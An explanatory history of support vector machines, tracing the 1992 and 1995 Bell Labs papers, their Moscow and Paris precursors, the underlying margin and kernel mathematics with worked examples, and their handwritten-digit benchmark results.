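# Support vector machines at Bell Labs: the 1992 and 1995 papers and their influence

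## Digit recognition at Bell Labs and the ideas the inventors combined

A support vector machine (SVM) is a method for sorting things into two classes. It learns from examples whose class is already known and draws the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples. This distance is called the margin. The method took its modern form in two papers from AT&T Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) combined the widest-margin boundary with kernels, functions that allow curved boundaries to be drawn with the mathematics of flat ones. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) changed the method to allow some errors. SVMs were a leading machine learning method in the 2000s, before neural networks displaced them.

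Most of the ideas behind support vector machines predated 1992. The widest-margin boundary and the kernel came from two competing laboratories at the same Moscow institute in the 1960s, and two physicists in Paris developed their own widest-margin method in 1987. Bell Labs brought together people who knew all of this work and gave them the practical problem of reading handwritten postal codes to try it on.

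### Learning from labelled examples

A scanned digit of 16 by 16 pixels is a list of 256 grey values, or a point x in a space of 256 dimensions. Suppose people have labelled several thousand such images. The task is to find, from these examples alone, a rule that labels new images correctly. A rule's generalization is how well it does on new images.

In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, a paper from his first years at Bell Labs, Vapnik described the learning task in general terms. Inputs are drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, and a "supervisor" labels each one. The learning machine has a family of functions f(x, w), one for each setting of its adjustable parameters w, and learning means choosing one of them. With two classes, the goal is to minimize the probability of error on a new example. That probability can't be computed because the distribution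 is unknown, so the natural procedure is to choose the function that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. Vapnik's theory concerns when a function chosen this way will also have a low probability of error on new examples.

The simplest useful family consists of hyperplanes, flat boundaries of the form w·x + b = 0. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Points where w·x + b is positive go to one class and the rest to the other. A richer family adds products of pairs of pixels as inputs, which allows curved boundaries but raises the number of inputs from 256 to about 33,000. The postal collection that Cortes and Vapnik used had 7,300 training images. A rule with more adjustable weights than training examples can usually fit the training set perfectly, including its accidents and wrong labels, and then do badly on new images, a problem called overfitting.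 Cortes and Vapnik trace this concern to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1936 recommended linear rules even for problems whose ideal solution was quadratic, because small samples could not reliably determine so many parameters.

Capacity is how much a family of rules can fit. One measure of it is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and his Moscow colleague Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Three points in a plane, not all on one line, can be labelled with two classes in 2³ = 8 ways, and for each labelling there is a line that separates the classes. This is impossible with four points, wherever they are placed. For example, if they form a square, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, and if one point is inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Lines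 in a plane therefore have VC dimension 3. Hyperplanes in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1, which is 257 for the digit images.

The VC dimension, written h, enters a guarantee that Vapnik gives for ℓ training examples. With probability 1 − η, every rule in the family satisfies

probability of error < training error + √[(h(ln(2ℓ/h) + 1) − ln η) / ℓ]

With h = 257, ℓ = 7,300 and 95 percent confidence, the last term is about 0.42. The bound therefore guarantees only that a hyperplane separating the 4s from all other digits without training errors would be wrong on at most about 42 percent of new images. A rule that always answered "not a 4" would be wrong on roughly 10 percent. The bound is far too loose to predict an error rate, and Vapnik used it to guide a trade-off instead. A bigger family of rules lowers the first term and raises the last. His principle of structural risk minimization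 is to nest families in order of increasing VC dimension, find the best rule in each, and keep the one with the smallest sum of the two terms.

For the family with 33,000 inputs, h exceeds the number of examples, so the formula gives no guarantee. This was the standard reason to avoid such families. In *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers*, Guyon, Boser and Vapnik acknowledged that they are usually impractical because they need huge amounts of data to generalize well, but argued that this problem could be avoided.

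### Larry Jackel's group

Larry Jackel headed the Adaptive Systems Research Group, which studied these questions using real data. Corinna Cortes, who first came as a summer intern, told the computing society ACM (2023) that physicists like her were then moving into neural networks from the theory of spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet. The group also included Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou, Patrice Simard, Sara Solla and Isabelle Guyon.

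LeCun arrived in October 1988 with code for what became the convolutional network. He told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that the group gave him a big computer and about 7,000 digits from postal codes, a huge set at the time. Within two months, he said, his networks beat every earlier result on that set. A convolutional network passes the image through several layers. In the early layers, each unit takes input from a small patch of pixels, and the network uses the same weights at every position, so a stroke produces the same response wherever it falls. The network learns its weights by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to find how each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Development groups at Bell Labs saw potential products in this work, and in the mid-1990s machines built on it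 were reading the amounts on cheques.

On the postal test set of 2,007 digits, LeCun's five-layer network, later known as LeNet1, had an error rate of 5.1 percent, compared with about 2.5 percent for people. Vapnik joined the group from Moscow in this period. The Institute of Control Sciences' *Vladimir N. Vapnik* dates the move to 1990, while the Franklin Institute's *Vladimir Vapnik* describes a long visit in 1989 and a permanent move in 1991. His theory was first used to improve the networks. He reported that a training method with a special penalty on large weights cut the error to 4.1 percent, smoothing the input images gave 3.95 percent, and Bottou reached 3.3 percent by fitting a separate rule to the neighbourhood of each new image. Vapnik concluded that dramatic gains required new principles rather than minor changes to algorithms.

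### Two Moscow laboratories and a letter from Paris

Vapnik had brought with him an almost thirty-year-old algorithm called the generalized portrait, which he and Chervonenkis had developed as young researchers in Aleksandr Lerner's laboratory at the Institute of Control Sciences. It constructs a hyperplane between two classes of patterns. The calculation uses the input vectors only through their scalar products, where the scalar product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. According to Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman (2015), in *Measures of Complexity*, a volume in Chervonenkis's honour, the institute had no digital computer yet, so the two men worked out the scalar products by hand and entered them into an analog machine by adjusting resistors. Needing only scalar products made the calculation convenient in 1963, and it later made it possible to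 use kernels with the method.

Sources disagree on the date. Chervonenkis (2013), in *Early History of Support Vector Machines*, says the work began in 1962 and was published in 1964, although a paper by Vapnik and Lerner on generalized portraits appeared in the 1963 volume of the same Russian journal. Cortes and Vapnik date the "optimal hyperplane", the one with the widest margin, to 1965. The dates may differ partly because there were two versions. Boser and colleagues distinguish the generalized portrait, which fixes the offset b in advance, from a variant that adjusts w and b together to get the widest possible margin. For the variant, they cite a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

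The theory of capacity grew out of the same algorithm. It addresses why a rule that makes no errors on the training set should make few on new data. An early answer, from 1964, covered only a finite number N of possible rules. With high probability, a rule that makes no training errors has an error probability of at most about log N divided by the number of examples. Critics objected that this was a very special case, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the labellings that an infinite family of rules can produce on a given number of points. They found that the count grows either exponentially with the number of points or no faster than a polynomial determined by the VC dimension. In *In hindsight*, Bottou (2013) identifies their short 1968 paper as the first to set out the foundations of the theory.

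Mark Aizerman ran a different laboratory at the institute, and in 1964 he, Emmanuel Braverman and Lev Rozonoer published the method of potential functions. The name comes from physics, because the method treats each training example like an electric charge, positive for one class and negative for the other, whose influence fades with distance. It classifies a new point by the sign of the sum of the influences there. The function K(x, x′) that gives the influence of x′ at x is now called a kernel. Under certain conditions, it equals the dot product of the two points after they are mapped into another space, the feature space, which often has an enormous number of dimensions. A sum of potentials then defines a hyperplane in that space. The method corrected the charges when it made mistakes, but it did not look for a wide margin, as the other laboratory's method did. According to Vovk and colleagues,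 the institute's director, Vadim Trapeznikov, deliberately fostered rivalry between laboratories.

The third precursor, Krauth and Mézard's *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks* (1987), studied associative memory, in which a network of N two-state neurons stores patterns and should recover the right one from a damaged copy. They defined a stability Δ, which measures how firmly the connections hold every stored pattern, and showed that with connections of size at most 1/√N, the network repairs up to Δ√N/2 wrong bits in a single step. They therefore looked for the connections with the largest Δ. When the weight vector has length one, this amounts to finding the axis of the narrowest cone that encloses all the patterns. The patterns on the surface of the cone determine the answer, much as the examples nearest the boundary determine an SVM.

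Krauth and Mézard's "minimum-overlap" algorithm starts with all weights at zero. At each step it finds the pattern with the smallest overlap (dot product) with the current weights and adds a small multiple of that pattern to them. It stops once every pattern's overlap reaches a threshold c. Krauth and Mézard proved that it stops after finitely many steps whenever a solution exists, and that the result approaches the best possible stability as c grows. They also suggested that allowing a few errors might make the memory more robust, which is similar to the idea behind the 1995 paper.

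### How the pieces met in 1991

Guyon knew two of these lines of work before she reached Bell Labs. In *Data Mining History*, she recalls comparing neural networks with kernel methods, including potential functions, in Paris in 1989 with her doctoral advisors Gérard Dreyfus and Léon Personnaz. She also recalls that the algorithm of Krauth and Mézard caught her attention. The methods they had found to fall short of optimal stability included her own, from a 1985 paper with Personnaz and Dreyfus, which gave her a reason to notice their work, though she does not mention it. At Bell Labs she used their idea to widen the margins of neural networks. She shared an office with Vapnik, who was promoting his own algorithm from the 1960s, and they had heated discussions.

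Guyon's husband, Bernhard Boser, was building special hardware for neural networks in the same group. The couple were about to move to Berkeley, and Boser decided to spend his remaining three months programming Vapnik's algorithm. The linear version had some success. Vapnik then suggested using products of features as inputs. For digit images, this means 33,000 inputs for pairs of pixels and more than a hundred million for products of up to four. Guyon proposed using the kernel from the potential-function method instead, which gives the same result without computing each product. Vapnik resisted at first, she writes, because the method's inventors had belonged to the competing team at his old institute, but Boser tried the kernel anyway.

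This is one participant's recollection, written many years later, and it contains at least one error. Guyon dates the paper by Krauth and Mézard to 1989, two years late. Other evidence supports the outline. The 1992 paper includes a note that Boser did part of the work at Bell Labs before leaving for Berkeley, and it cites the generalized portrait, the potential functions and Krauth and Mézard. In *Support Vector Machine Software*, Bottou, who was there, also dates the addition of the kernel to 1991 and credits Boser with the first program, which followed ideas in a 1982 book by Vapnik. But Guyon's recollection is the only evidence for who proposed the kernel and whether Vapnik objected.

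Vapnik has given a different account of the invention. He and Guyon shared a prize from the BBVA Foundation, a Spanish science funder, with Bernhard Schölkopf, who later extended kernel methods. In *Acceptance speech*, Vapnik (2021) said that he and Chervonenkis had introduced support vector machines in the mid-1960s and that he, Guyon and Schölkopf had "further developed this approach". He did not mention kernels or Boser. In her own *Acceptance speech* for the prize, Guyon (2021) thanked Boser for implementing "the very first Support Vector Machine algorithm". Yet in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) had dated only the theory to the 1960s and support vector machines to the mid-1990s.

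The two speeches do not contradict each other on any event, but they differ over what the name "SVM" covers. Vapnik and Chervonenkis already had the widest-margin hyperplane in Moscow, while its combination with a kernel dates from Boser's last months at Bell Labs, so the origin of the SVM depends on whether the definition includes the kernel. Bottou called the group's second program GP2, for Generalized Portrait version 2, which is a small point in Vapnik's favour.

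## The 1992 paper: the widest margin and the kernel

Boser, Guyon and Vapnik presented their training method in July 1992 at a workshop on learning theory in Pittsburgh. They described it again in a companion paper for NIPS, a conference on neural networks, with Guyon as first author.

### From the widest margin to the shortest vector

Suppose there are ℓ training examples x₁, …, x_ℓ, and each has a label yᵢ, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A fixed mapping φ turns an input x into a point φ(x) in feature space. For a digit image, φ(x) might list every pixel and every product of two pixels. The classifier computes

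D(x) = w·φ(x) + b

and picks the class by the sign of D(x). The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane D(x) = 0, and a step of length one in the direction of w changes D by ‖w‖, the length of w. A point where D equals 3 is therefore at distance 3/‖w‖ from the hyperplane. The margin is the smallest value of yᵢD(xᵢ)/‖w‖ in the training set, and training means finding the w and b that make this smallest value as large as possible.

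Many pairs of w and b describe the same hyperplane, because doubling both doubles D everywhere and leaves the boundary where it was. Boser and colleagues removed this freedom by choosing the scale at which the nearest examples have yᵢD(xᵢ) = 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, so the widest margin belongs to the shortest w:

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

The factor ½ only tidies the algebra later.

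The informal argument for a wide margin is that new examples of a class tend to fall in or near the region its training examples span, so a boundary far from both classes' regions leaves the most room for variation. Small errors in the computed weights also do less harm when the margin is wide. But Boser and colleagues warned that the boundary with the widest margin is not guaranteed to generalize best.

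The perceptron rule and least squares also produce hyperplanes. The perceptron rule corrects w after each mistake and stops when there are none left. It can end at any boundary that separates the classes, depending on the starting weights and the order of the examples. Least squares minimizes the average of (D(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², so every example affects the boundary, even those far on the correct side. For instance, an example with label +1 and D = 5 adds 16 to the sum. The widest-margin method minimizes the largest loss instead of the average, and only the examples nearest the boundary affect the result.

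### One weight per example

The minimization above has one unknown for each feature. In *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, written at Bell Labs, Burges (1998) counted 183,181,376 different products of four pixels in a 16 by 16 image. No 1992 workstation could fit that many weights directly. Boser and colleagues instead solved the dual problem, which has one unknown for each training example.

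The dual comes from a standard technique for optimization under constraints. Each condition gets a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0, and all the conditions go into a single function:

L = ½‖w‖² − Σ αᵢ[yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b) − 1]

The solution is the point where L is smallest in w and b and largest in the multipliers. If w violates condition i, the bracket is negative and L grows without limit as αᵢ increases, so w cannot be the solution. If w more than satisfies the condition, the bracket is positive and L is largest when αᵢ = 0. A multiplier can therefore be above zero only for an example with yᵢD(xᵢ) = 1, which lies exactly on the edge of the margin.

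At the solution, the derivatives of L with respect to w and b are zero, which gives two equations:

w = Σ αᵢyᵢφ(xᵢ) and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

So w is a weighted sum of training examples, and only those with αᵢ above zero contribute. These are the support vectors, or "supporting patterns" in the 1992 papers. Deleting all the other examples and training again would give the same boundary. Burges compares the boundary to a stiff sheet, with each support vector pushing on it from its own side with force αᵢ. The second equation means that the forces cancel, and the formula for w ensures that the sheet does not turn.

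Guyon and colleagues point out that Hebb's rule, an older method for training neural networks, also writes w as a sum of examples. It multiplies each training example by its label and takes the average, so every example has weight 1/ℓ. In the widest-margin solution the weights are unequal, and most are usually zero.

Putting the two equations back into L eliminates w and b and leaves the dual problem:

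maximize Σ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)
subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

Once the weights are known, b follows from the fact that yᵢD(xᵢ) = 1 for any support vector.

### Replacing the dot product

In the dual problem, the training examples appear only in dot products φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ), so a kernel K(xᵢ, xⱼ) can take their place during training. It can do the same in the finished classifier, which becomes

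D(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b.

The main kernel in the 1992 experiments was K(x, x′) = (x·x′ + 1)^q. Expanding it gives every product of up to q pixels, each with a constant factor. For q = 4 this gives about 186 million features, but computing K for two images takes only 256 multiplications, some additions and a fourth power. Guyon and colleagues also list the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ), where the constant γ sets how fast similarity fades with distance. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so no program could write out φ(x) in full.

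A function K qualifies as a kernel only if it is a dot product in some space. The usual test is Mercer's condition, which for a finite set of examples means that the matrix of values K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. If a kernel fails the test, the dual problem may have no maximum. The 1992 list includes the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(γ x·x′), which Burges notes is valid only for certain parameter settings. This kernel attracted interest because it makes the classifier a neural network with one hidden layer and one hidden unit per support vector, so training determines the network's size. In the digit experiments, this kernel did no better than an exponential kernel.

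The hyperplane is halfway between the classes in feature space, but the corresponding boundary in the original input space need not be. Boser and colleagues plotted the boundaries that two kernels produced for the same small set of points, and the quadratic kernel's boundary passed much closer to one class than to the other. This can happen because a polynomial mapping stretches some regions of the input space more than others. The kernel therefore determines what "far from the examples" means, and the theory of the margin gives little help in choosing it.

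### A single optimum and its cost

Training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. If two different vectors w satisfied all the conditions and were equally short, their midpoint would be shorter than either, and it would also satisfy the conditions because these are linear. So there is only one shortest w. On a straight path from any other permitted w to this one, ½‖w‖² starts to fall at once, so no other point is a local minimum. A multilayer network trained by backpropagation has no such guarantee, and its result can depend on the initial weights.

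The weights αᵢ are not always unique, even though the boundary is. In Burges's example, the points are the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and a vertical line separates the two on the right from the two on the left. Weights of 1/4 on all four corners give w = (1, 0), and so do weights of 1/2 on the top two and zero on the bottom two.

The dual has ℓ unknowns and a table of ℓ² kernel values, whatever the dimension of the feature space. It therefore suits problems with more features than examples, such as 7,300 digits with 186 million features, but not problems with few features and millions of examples. For the 7,300 digits, the table has about 53 million entries. To avoid handling the whole table at once, Boser and colleagues trained on a first chunk of the data and kept only its support vectors. They then added the examples from the next chunk that violated the margin and trained again,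 repeating this until the boundary separated the whole set. Each boundary took less than five minutes of computer time. Guyon and colleagues found that the time grew roughly with the square of the number of support vectors.

### A worked example

The smallest problem that needs a curved boundary is exclusive-or (XOR). Its four points are the corners (±1, ±1) again, but now the label is x₁x₂, so opposite corners belong to the same class and no straight line separates the classes. Let K(x, x′) = (x·x′ + 1)².

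The dot product of a corner with itself is 2, so K = 9. With the opposite corner it is −2 and with a neighbouring corner it is 0, and K = 1 in both cases. Every kernel value is therefore 1, plus an extra 8 when a corner meets itself. The double sum in the dual becomes 8 Σ αᵢ² + (Σ αᵢyᵢ)², and the constraint makes the last term zero. What remains is to maximize

Σ (αᵢ − 4αᵢ²).

Each term is largest at αᵢ = 1/8. Equal weights also satisfy the constraint, because there are two corners in each class. All four points are thus support vectors, and the decision function is

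D(x) = ⅛[(x₁ + x₂ + 1)² + (−x₁ − x₂ + 1)² − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)² − (−x₁ + x₂ + 1)²] + b = x₁x₂ + b.

Since D must equal 1 at (1, 1), b is zero. The method recovers the labelling rule x₁x₂, and the boundary is the two coordinate axes.

Multiplying out the kernel gives the six features 1, √2x₁, √2x₂, √2x₁x₂, x₁² and x₂². The solution uses only √2x₁x₂, with a weight of 1/√2, so ‖w‖ = 1/√2 and the margin in the feature space is √2.

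Meila (2023), in *Support Vector Machines and Kernel Machines*, separates the same points with the three features x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. The rule is again x₁x₂, but the margin is 1 instead of √2 because the x₁x₂ feature is no longer multiplied by √2. Margins can be compared only within one feature space, so a margin of √2 under one kernel is no better than a margin of 1 under another.

### Counting support vectors to bound the error

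Boser and colleagues also gave a bound on the error that does not include the number of features. It uses the leave-one-out method, which removes one training example, trains on the rest, tests on the removed example, and repeats this for all ℓ examples.

If the removed example is not a support vector, its weight was already zero. The old solution then still meets every requirement of the smaller problem, so the boundary stays where it was and classifies the removed example correctly. Only support vectors can produce errors, and the number of leave-one-out errors is at most the number of support vectors. The removed example also played no part in training, so it is as good as a new one. Averaged over all possible training sets, this gives

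expected error ≤ expected number of support vectors / ℓ,

where the error is that of a classifier trained on ℓ − 1 examples. Boser and colleagues tightened the count slightly by including only linearly independent support vectors. If 100 out of 7,300 examples were typically support vectors, the expected error would be at most about 1.4 percent for one boundary, even in a space with billions of dimensions. Unlike the bound from the VC dimension, this one can be useful when features far outnumber examples.

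For XOR the bound is 4/4, or 100 percent, so it rules out no error rate. The actual leave-one-out error is also 100 percent. Training on all four corners recovers the rule x₁x₂, but training without the corner (1, 1) gives D(1, 1) = −1/3, which has the wrong sign. By symmetry, the same happens when any other corner is left out.

Burges called the leave-one-out bound elegant but had yet to find a use for it. He wrote that in many situations the error rises even though the number of support vectors falls. He trained classifiers with Gaussian kernels of different widths on 10,000 digits from another collection and tested them on 60,000 more. The leave-one-out bound moved in one direction across the whole range of widths, so it could not identify the best one. A bound based on the VC dimension, which he estimated from the margin and the spread of the data, was about a hundred times too high but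 reached its minimum at the same width as the test error. The number of support vectors explains how a classifier with billions of features can generalize, but it is a poor guide for choosing between classifiers.

### Results on handwritten digits

The experiments used the postal collection and a second set of 1,200 clean digits written by ten people, half for training and half for testing. Since the method separates only two classes, Boser and colleagues trained ten classifiers, one for each digit against all the others, and assigned each new image to the digit whose classifier had the largest output.

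Guyon and colleagues reported these error rates on the mail digits. The feature counts here include every distinct product once, and for the higher degrees they are lower than the paper's rough estimates.

| Degree of polynomial | Features | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 33,000 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 2.9 million | 5.2% |
| 4 | 186 million | 4.9% |
| 5 | 9.7 billion | 5.2% |

In the table, the classifier with 9.7 billion features had a lower error than the one with 33,000, although by the usual reasoning about capacity it should have overfit badly with 7,300 examples. Boser and colleagues found that the number of support vectors and the error both dropped sharply up to degree 3 and then hardly changed.

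The degree 4 classifier had an error rate of 4.9 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for LeCun's network. On about 2,000 test images, that is a difference of only four errors, while chance alone would change either count by about ten. The 4.9 percent is also slightly optimistic, because degree 4 was the best of five settings on the test set. The two methods performed about equally well, and the group had already reached 3.3 percent on these digits with other methods.

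The result is more impressive because the network's layers used the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together, while the polynomial kernel did not. Burges points out that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change the results of an SVM of this kind, but would severely handicap the best networks. Some knowledge of images also helped the SVM. Blurring the digits slightly, so that small shifts of a stroke mattered less, reduced the error considerably on the clean set and by a smaller amount on the mail set, which had far more training examples.

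Comparing two linear classifiers isolates the effect of the margin, because both choose from the same family of hyperplanes. On the mail digits, a one-layer network that minimized the average squared error misclassified more than 25 percent of test images. The widest-margin hyperplane misclassified 15.2 percent, before the data was cleaned. On the clean digits, the one-layer network misclassified 12.7 percent, and the widest-margin hyperplane again did better.

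### Bad examples

The mail collection included meaningless and mislabelled images. Removing them from the training set, but not from the test set, cut the linear classifier's error from 15.2 percent to the 10.5 percent shown in the table.

The method helped to find these images. At the solution, the weights αᵢ add up to ‖w‖², which is 1 divided by the square of the margin. (In the XOR example, four weights of 1/8 add up to 1/2, and the margin is √2.) The examples with the largest weights therefore do the most to narrow the margin, so they are the first to check. Boser and colleagues ranked the support vectors by weight so that a person could look through the top of the list. They considered this an advantage over least squares, where odd examples go unnoticed.

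But the size of the improvement shows how fragile the method was. A hard margin has to satisfy every training example, so one wrongly labelled image near the boundary can tilt the hyperplane. If the classes overlap, no hyperplane meets the conditions and the dual problem has no solution. A kernel of higher degree can restore the separation, but only by bending the boundary around the wrong labels. A program can't safely delete every example with a large weight, because some are correct images of rare handwriting styles, which Guyon and colleagues said must stay. Someone had to check each suspect example until the 1995 paper let the optimization tolerate some errors with a penalty.

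## The 1995 paper: a margin that tolerates errors

Cortes and Vapnik submitted *Support-Vector Networks* in May 1993, less than a year after the Pittsburgh workshop. They kept the kernel and the dual problem from 1992 but no longer required every training example to lie outside the margin.

### Measuring errors instead of counting them

Cortes and Vapnik noted that when no hyperplane separates the classes, finding the one with the fewest training errors is in general NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve large cases in a reasonable time. Choosing which examples to misclassify is the hard part. In their experiments on postal digits, a linear classifier misclassified 34 of the 7,300 training images on average, and there are about 10⁹³ ways to choose 34 images out of 7,300.

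They measured the errors instead. Each example gets a slack variable ξᵢ, the amount by which it falls short of the required margin:

yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, with ξᵢ ≥ 0.

An example on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin has zero slack. An example with slack between 0 and 1 is inside the margin but on the correct side, and one with slack above 1 is misclassified. The total slack is therefore at least the number of training errors.

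Cortes and Vapnik first considered adding up ξᵢ^σ for a very small power σ. With σ = 0.01, a slack of 0.5 contributes 0.993 and a slack of 3 contributes 1.011, so the sum is almost exactly the number of examples that fall short. But minimizing this sum is as hard as counting. At σ = 1 the problem becomes convex, so training cannot get stuck at a poor solution, and this is the smallest power for which that holds. Their soft-margin hyperplane solves

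minimize ½‖w‖² + C·F(Σ ξᵢ),

where F is an increasing convex function with F(0) = 0, and the constant C sets the price of slack against the width of the margin. In the experiments, F squared the total slack. The appendix also covers F(u) = u, which is now the standard form.

Slack is only a stand-in for the number of errors. One example with a slack of 5 adds as much to the penalty as five examples that lie exactly on the boundary, so a single badly mislabelled image can pull the boundary towards it. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the linear version as minimizing the "hinge loss", max(0, 1 − yD(x)), which is easier to minimize than the number of errors, the quantity the theory is about. In small experiments with points in a plane, Cortes and Vapnik reached the fewest errors possible for a quadratic boundary, but the method does not guarantee this.

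With linear slack, the dual problem changes only in that each weight must now satisfy 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C. Each extra unit of slack adds C to the objective, so no weight can exceed C. In Burges's picture of the boundary as a stiff sheet, C is the greatest force that any one example can exert. Examples with weights strictly between 0 and C lie on the edge of the margin, and every example with positive slack has weight C. Because the weights are capped, there is a solution even when the classes overlap.

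Squaring the total slack penalizes the largest weight instead of capping the weights at a fixed value. If some slack remains at the solution, the same hyperplane also solves the standard linear version, with C replaced by 2C times the total slack. The 1995 results therefore apply to the linear version too, although the values of C are not comparable.

### An example on a line

Suppose two negative examples lie at −2 and positive examples at 2 and −1. The positive example at −1 is much closer to the negatives than to the other positive. It could be mislabeled, or the positive class could extend that far.

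With linear slack and C between 0.5 and 2, the negatives stay on the edge of the margin, because moving the edge past them would incur slack twice. This means −2w + b = −1, so D(−1) = w − 1 and the example at −1 has slack 2 − w. The objective becomes

½w² + C(2 − w),

which is smallest at w = C. The margin is then 1/C and the boundary is at −2 + 1/C.

| C | Boundary | Margin | Slack of the example at −1 |
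|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

When C is at least 2, the result is the hard-margin solution, in which the example at −1 has a weight of 2. At C = 1, this example is on the boundary. At C = 0.5, it is misclassified, even though a boundary without errors exists, because widening the margin lowers the objective more than the added slack raises it. Reducing C further, down to 0.1, changes nothing.

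The choice of C affects predictions. A new point at −1.2 is classified as positive if C is 2 and negative if C is 1. The four examples don't show which prediction is right, so users usually choose C by testing several values on examples kept out of training.

With the squared total and C = 1, the solution has w = 4/3, a boundary at −1.25 and a total slack of 2/3. The linear version gives the same solution with C = 4/3. The squared version approaches the hard margin as C grows but never reaches it, because a very small total slack adds almost nothing to the objective when squared.

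### Postal digits again

Cortes and Vapnik trained polynomial classifiers of degree 1 to 7 on the postal collection, again with one classifier per digit. The last column shows the average number of support vectors divided by 7,300, the number of training images. This ratio is the leave-one-out bound on the error of a single classifier.

| Degree | Test error, all ten digits | Support vectors per classifier | Bound for one classifier |
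|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 200 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 127 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 148 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 165 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 175 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 4.2% | 185 | 2.5% |
| 7 | 4.3% | 190 | 2.6% |

Cortes and Vapnik estimated that the feature space grew from 256 dimensions for a polynomial of degree 1 to about 10¹⁶ for degree 7. Counting each distinct product of pixel values only once gives about 1.6 × 10¹³ dimensions for degree 7, which is two billion times the number of training images. Yet the error hardly changed after degree 3.

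The best ordinary two-layer network had an error rate of 6.6 percent, and two decision-tree methods had rates of 16 and 17 percent. People still did far better, at 2.5 percent. The gap between 4.3 percent and LeNet1's 5.1 percent is only 16 test images, which is suggestive but not decisive.

Soft margins were probably not the main reason the error rate fell from the 4.9 percent of 1992. Cortes and Vapnik also centred the digits and straightened slanted ones before training, and the more flexible classifiers made few training errors for a soft margin to tolerate. At degree 2, the classifiers misclassified only four training images in total.

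### Sixty thousand digits

The postal test set was too small to separate good methods. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, reported a larger comparison at Bell Labs using digits from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's training digits came from census workers and its test digits from uncooperative high school students, so programs that did well on the training set often failed on the test set. The Bell Labs group mixed the two sources to make similar training and test sets. The result, MNIST, had 60,000 training images, and the benchmark used 10,000 test images.

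Cortes and Vapnik had two weeks, enough to train only one type of classifier. They chose degree 4 and did no preprocessing.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 8.4% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.4% |
| LeNet1 | 1.7% |
| Fully connected network | 1.6% |
| Soft-margin SVM | 1.1% |
| LeNet4 | 1.1% |
| LeNet5 | 0.9% |
| Three LeNet4 networks combined | 0.7% |

LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 0.1 percentage points, so the SVM clearly beat LeNet1 and tied with LeNet4. LeNet1 was a weak comparison by then. It had about 3,000 adjustable weights, a number chosen for the smaller postal collection, and it received the images at reduced resolution. LeNet4 was a larger network designed for the new data. The two best results relied on artificially distorted copies of the training digits.

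The SVM matched LeNet4 even though its kernel, as in 1992, used no information about which pixels were neighbours. The fully connected network also lacked this information, and it did worse than the SVM even though it received straightened images.

The SVM recognized digits more slowly than LeNet4 and used more memory because it had to store thousands of support vectors and compare each new image with them. On a workstation of the time, it took about two seconds to recognize a digit, compared with 0.03 seconds for LeNet4, and needed 11 megabytes of memory instead of 0.07. Training took about 10 days, compared with 14 for LeNet4.

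### Does the wide margin explain the accuracy?

Cortes and Vapnik gave two explanations for why their classifiers did not overfit. One was the small number of support vectors. In the postal experiments, the bound on a single classifier's error never exceeded 3 percent, and the measured error never exceeded 1.5 percent. At degree 4, the bound was 165 support vectors divided by 7,300 training examples, or 2.3 percent. The 4.3 percent in the table is higher because it is the error of all ten classifiers used together. The theorem uses the average number of support vectors over many training sets, so using the number from one set is an approximation.

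The bound also held for all ten MNIST classifiers, though it was 6 to 12 times too high. The classifier for the digit 1 had the fewest support vectors (989) and the fewest test errors (14), while the classifier for 9 had the most of both (2,765 and 63). The number of support vectors therefore gives some idea of which digits are hard to classify, but it is less useful for choosing a kernel. On the postal digits, degree 2 had the lowest bound, but every higher degree had a lower test error.

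The other explanation was structural risk minimization, and it depends on the margin itself:

1. With high probability, a classifier's error is at most its training error plus a term that grows with the VC dimension of its family.
2. If a family contains only hyperplanes with a short w, its VC dimension can be much smaller than the number of features.
3. The hard-margin method keeps the training error at zero and finds the shortest w, so it selects from the family with the smallest VC dimension.

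The widest margin would then give the best guarantee. The soft margin extends this idea, since lowering C allows some training error in exchange for a shorter w.

Burges made the link between margin and VC dimension precise. If all the data lie in a ball of radius R and the margin must be at least γ, the VC dimension is at most R²/γ², rounded up, plus one. In a circle of radius 1, for example, three evenly spaced points can be separated however they are labelled if the required margin is at most 0.75. With a wider margin, only two points can, and from a margin of 1 upwards only one. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, so a margin of one tenth of the radius limits the VC dimension to 101 even in a space with billions of dimensions.

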